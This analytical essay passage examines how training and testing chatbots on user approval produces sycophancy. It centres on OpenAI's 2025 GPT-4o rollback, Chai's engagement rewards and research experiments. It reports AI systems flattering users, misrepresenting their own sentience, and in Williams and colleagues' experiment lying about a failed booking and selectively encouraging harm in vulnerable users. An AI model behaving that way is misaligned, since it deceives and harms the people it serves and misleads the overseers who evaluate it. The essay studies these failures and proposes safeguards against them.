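Meta's internal research compliance board approved the study and judged its risk minimal, which is more review than many product tests get. Han and colleagues add that they analysed de-identified conversations under the platform's Terms of Service. De-identification protects users' privacy but doesn't protect their interests while they talk to the chatbot. As in Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, accepting general terms also differs from agreeing to take part in a study.

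A slightly warmer tone probably posed little risk to someone who wanted a recipe. But the rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a change of tone could matter much more. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined heavy chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Conversations went on for more than twice as long on average after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience.

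These correlations come from an unusual group of users and don't show that Meta's variants harmed anyone, but they are why a reviewer should ask for separate results on emotional conversations. The paper reports changes in the rate of heart reactions for these conversations but no measure of harm, and it mentions no special protection for minors or people in distress.

### Later evidence on training from reactions

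Nie and colleagues' report is the closest thing to an independent check, although the two projects overlapped in time and studied different products. They tried five signals, including heart reactions, and concluded that models of user signals were unsuitable as direct rewards for online reinforcement learning. In their data, users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, but not to earlier clarifying questions, even when these led to a good answer. Their reward models could also score well by recognising the type of conversation or the user's earlier mood.

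These biases closely match the goodbyes and missing follow-up questions in the heart study. Nie and colleagues kept only two signals, thumbs up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They used these to help select responses for the model to imitate, and based the main reward on trained annotators' preferences. This is a safer use of reactions because a reaction model influences the policy less when it only helps rank examples than when it is the reward throughout reinforcement learning.

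When users correct a model's output, a team can train on the corrections instead of reactions. A correction shows what the model should have written, which a heart doesn't. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained Tencent's code-completion model on the code that programmers eventually left in place of its suggestions. Programmers' acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, though this isn't a full measure of the benefit, because an acceptance rate can rise partly because a model makes fewer suggestions. Most chatbot users never write a corrected answer, so this approach suits code and documents better than companionship.

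## When the test favours a worse model

A team can run a large, properly randomised A/B test and still release the worse model, because the test ranks variants only by what it measures. The best-documented case is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Users in the test liked the update, but it made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users or flattered them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

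### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company usually tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates them as a whole. The changes in the April update involved user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

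The combined model did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh these impressions against the good evaluation and A/B test results, and it decided to release the model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

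*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds several details to OpenAI's account, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidates and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user in over-the-top language.

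The two accounts differ on how much the company knew. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. If the employees are right, a better evaluation might not have been enough, because the people who saw the problem had no power to stop the launch.

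OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a version from late March called GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

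The cause is less certain than the sequence of events. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes might have contributed, and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Employees told the Times that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The system prompt may have contributed too. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that a hacker extracted a prompt telling the model to "match the user's vibe", and that a later prompt told it to avoid flattery instead.

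### How the test was bound to miss it

The first flaw is that nobody measured sycophancy, so no result could count against HH for being sycophantic. The risk was known. OpenAI's own rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022.

Second, OpenAI used short-term approval both to train the model and to judge it. Its A/B test looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If flattery raises all three, their agreement adds little evidence that the model is better.

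Choosing among several candidates makes this worse. Suppose approval is the sum of a model's usefulness and the appeal of its flattery, and the two vary independently between candidates, with standard deviations of 1 point for usefulness and 2 for flattery. The most popular of five candidates will score about 2.6 points above the average one. About 2.1 of those points come from flattery and 0.5 from usefulness. Testing with more users would make the 2.6 estimate more precise, but most of the gap would still come from flattery.

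Combining changes can also produce behaviour that none of them produces alone. Suppose the main reward favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 1 point, and three changes each add 0.4 points to the flattering reply. The honest reply still leads by 0.6 with any one change, but with all three the flattering reply leads by 0.2, and training moves the model towards it. OpenAI evaluated the combined model but missed the problem because its evaluations didn't cover the behaviour that had changed. When a combined model fails, the team can find the cause by training versions that each leave out one change.

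### One per cent badly harmed

The last flaw is that OpenAI relied on averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people, such as the users in crisis described earlier. A team can find that harm in its ratings only if those users notice it. Suppose a new variant helps 99% of users slightly and harms 1% badly, as measured on a 100-point scale of how well the chatbot serves them.

| Change, in points | 99% of users | 1% of users | Average |
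|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | +1 | −50 | +0.49 |
| Ratings, if harmed users notice | +1 | −50 | +0.49 |
| Ratings, if harmed users are pleased | +1 | +5 | +1.04 |

With 100,000 users in each arm and a standard deviation of 20 points, even the smaller gain in ratings is more than five standard errors from zero, so the test strongly favours the new variant. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so 1% is about five million people.

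If the harmed users notice, the team can find them in the same data by counting very low scores instead of averaging. If 2% of users score below 20 with the old variant and the harm pushes another 1% below 20, the count rises from about 2,000 to 3,000, a difference of 14 standard errors. The team can also compute a separate average for users it has reason to worry about, even if that group includes many who aren't harmed. If the group contains 5% of users, including all of the harmed 1%, its average falls by 9.2 points. The team has to define the group from information collected before the test.

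Neither method helps if the harmed users are pleased, because their ratings go up. The company then has to measure the harm directly, for example by having clinicians read a sample of conversations.

Real groups can be much smaller than 1%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. If a variant lowered this group's scores by 50 points, the overall average would fall by only 0.035 points, far too little to detect in the test above.

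### Two early warnings

Companies had optimised chatbots for users' reactions well before HH. Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained small reward models on the app's logs. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept a reply without asking for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. The chatbot's weights didn't change; it wrote several replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

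The team assigned new users to the three versions or to a chatbot with no reward model, and followed them for 30 days.

| The reward model predicts that the user | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention, so a short test of conversation length would have picked the wrong version even by Chai's own standards of engagement and user ratings. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether people were better off, and retention could rise by 30% because people value a chatbot or because they struggle to leave it. The Times also describes a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on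 average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but return visits are clearly a poor substitute for measuring welfare.

The second warning came from an experiment with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a safety-trained Llama model with eight billion parameters and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to people who wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. In another, it had to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error.

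Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and falsely claiming that it had made the booking. The team then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The reward favours this behaviour because good advice earns approval from 98% of users and bad advice earns it from the other 2%.

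Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerable users' descriptions to suggest gullibility, which makes these users easier to recognise than real vulnerable people, though they report that the result doesn't depend on that wording. They also had to assume which users reward bad advice. The experiment shows that a model can treat a small group badly without anyone intending it, but not how often this would happen in a real product. Standard tests may miss the problem, since the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

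### How flattery affects judgement and ratings

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has since tested whether users prefer responses that serve them badly, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or didn't. Those who got affirmation felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They still trusted the chatbot more and rated its responses higher, by 9% according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In another of the experiments, whether the chatbot sounded warm or mechanical made no significant difference to people's judgement. A company that removes the gushing tone but leaves the unwarranted agreement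 may therefore fix what users complain about without reducing the harm.

These effects come from a single conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Those with a sycophantic chatbot felt better understood by it than those with a neutral one, and the gap grew over the three weeks. They spent no less time with other people but were less satisfied with that contact (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference in satisfaction was small, and the team had registered the measure as exploratory. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

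Two other experiments suggest that the preference has a limit. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts. Under repeated pressure from a user who was wrong, the model finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to be very sycophantic. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. Their average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the ordinary model, and the sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, so its lower ratings aren't necessarily a reaction to disagreement.

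In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, on matters such as investing and giving to charity, with or without a chatbot's advice. The ordinary chatbot favoured whatever the user was already inclined to do, but its advice still brought people with opposite inclinations closer together. Extra sycophancy weakened this convergence, and people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot's advice also made answers more accurate where a right answer existed.

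The results are compatible if approval rises with agreeableness up to a point and then levels off or falls. Ordinary models may already be near that point, in which case ratings would discourage extreme flattery but give a company no reason to make its model more willing to disagree. The harm also seems to depend on the subject. Slanted investment advice can still contain useful facts, but when someone describes a quarrel, the chatbot gets only the user's side of it.

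### Can better tuning solve the problem?

Some researchers think that sycophancy follows from training on approval, however carefully a company sets the weights. Williams and colleagues argue that imperfect feedback is the root cause, so a more powerful training method would only exploit that feedback better. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Goldman that a full solution would need substantial changes to how companies train models. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, warned that telling a model not to be sycophantic might teach it to avoid only obvious sycophancy.

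OpenAI takes the opposite position, calling thumbs data often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. It attributes the April failure to problems of balance and monitoring. Conlon and Schwardmann provide some support for this view. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time, even though companies have been training on human preferences for years.

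Suppose a flattering reply scores 2 points higher than an honest one on user approval, which has a weight of 0.1 in training. The flattering reply then wins wherever the honest one leads by less than 0.2 points on the main reward. The honest reply may lead by 5 points on an arithmetic question, but by only 0.02 on whether to forgive a sister, where no answer can be checked. Halving the weight lowers the threshold to 0.1, so the honest reply wins in more conversations but still loses in the one about the sister.

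Tuning therefore controls how many conversations are affected, and personal ones are likely to improve last. Figures from Anthropic fit this pattern but don't show its cause. The developer Simon Willison quotes the company's 2026 study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

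User approval is not a safe reward for personal conversations, but it may well be safe for code or arithmetic, where a strong independent reward can outweigh it. A sensible policy is to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a minor signal where other checks are strong, and never to train on approval in personal conversations. Monitoring is still necessary because every new reward changes the balance between approval and the other rewards.

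### Testing the remedies

**Behaviour evaluations.** An evaluation for sycophancy would probably have caught HH, if a bad score could block the release. One score isn't enough, however. Naveed and Fain's mildly and strongly sycophantic versions both validated the user in 94.3% of responses, but when the team presented the same conflict from each person's side, the mild version told both people they were right in 40.7% of cases and the strong version in 62.7%. The limit for blocking a release should also be fixed in advance, or set relative to an older version known to behave well. A rule that HH must be no worse than the current model would have compared it with GG.

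The team can check for targeting by sending the same request with different descriptions of the user, one independent and one easily led, and comparing the answers. Filtering the training data is less reliable. When Williams and colleagues used a language model to remove harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures but began talking users out of the trip.

**Expert review with a veto.** The Model Behavior team was right about HH, but one success doesn't show how often such a team raises false alarms. Suppose five of 50 candidates have a serious problem, and reviewers flag 80% of the bad candidates and 20% of the good ones. They would flag four bad models and nine good ones. With that many false alarms, a flag shouldn't end a project, but it should stop the launch until the team has worked out what the reviewers noticed and measured it. A few days of investigation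 per flag does much less harm than a failed release to hundreds of millions of people. Reviewers should record their opinion before they see the A/B results.

**Delayed ratings.** In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Delaying the rating helps when users later discover a mistake, such as a bug, but it helps much less with flattery. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people still found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful after three weeks, and HH itself did well on return visits. The delayed question has to be about what happened, such as whether the user's plan worked or the quarrel got better, instead of how much the user likes the chatbot.

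A long holdout would have been little use for HH, which lasted only a few days, but more use for GG, which people kept using. It needs to measure welfare as well as usage. To detect a difference in social satisfaction as large as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found, a survey needs about 390 answers per arm. But if only 5% of users ask for personal advice, the average effect across all users is a twentieth as large, and the survey needs about 157,000 answers per arm. Surveying only people who were already asking for personal advice before the holdout began would need far fewer answers.

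If thumbs data trains the model, something other than approval should decide whether to release it. The company could ask users directly about flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than those designed not to be, so people can recognise it when asked, at least when the difference is large. The same short questionnaire, given to users in both arms, could serve as a guardrail metric. It would be less useful for subtle changes, and it would lose its value if the company later trained on the answers.

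### A rule that can overrule the test

These remedies work only if the team agrees beforehand that a good A/B result can't cancel them. A release rule could be:

1. Before training, the team lists the behaviours that can block a release and sets a limit for each.
2. A candidate that exceeds a limit doesn't go to users, even in a small test.
3. An unexplained objection from the expert reviewers stops the release until the team has investigated it.
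4. The A/B test has a main metric that wasn't a training reward, and the team checks very low scores and vulnerable groups separately.
5. Only someone outside the product team can grant an exception, with written reasons.

The third step would have stopped HH even though OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy.

### What companies had changed by late 2026

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to block launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating, and outside experts found it safer in conversations about mental health.

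Commercial pressure continued. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A team with that target has a strong reason to discount reviewers' objections, so someone independent needs to enforce the promise to block launches.

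OpenAI has since announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. This could provide some of the missing independence, but evaluating a model doesn't by itself give these groups a veto over its release. It remains unclear whether OpenAI has ever acted on its 2025 promise by stopping a model that users preferred.

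The models are still sycophantic in some respects. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 Hungarian news report from PCWPlus, describes a growing effort by OpenAI to make ChatGPT disagree when it has good reason. Yet GPT-5.4-mini, without being told to flatter anyone, agreed with users' stated opinions on 72% to 80% of Naveed and Fain's test questions, where a neutral model would average 50%.
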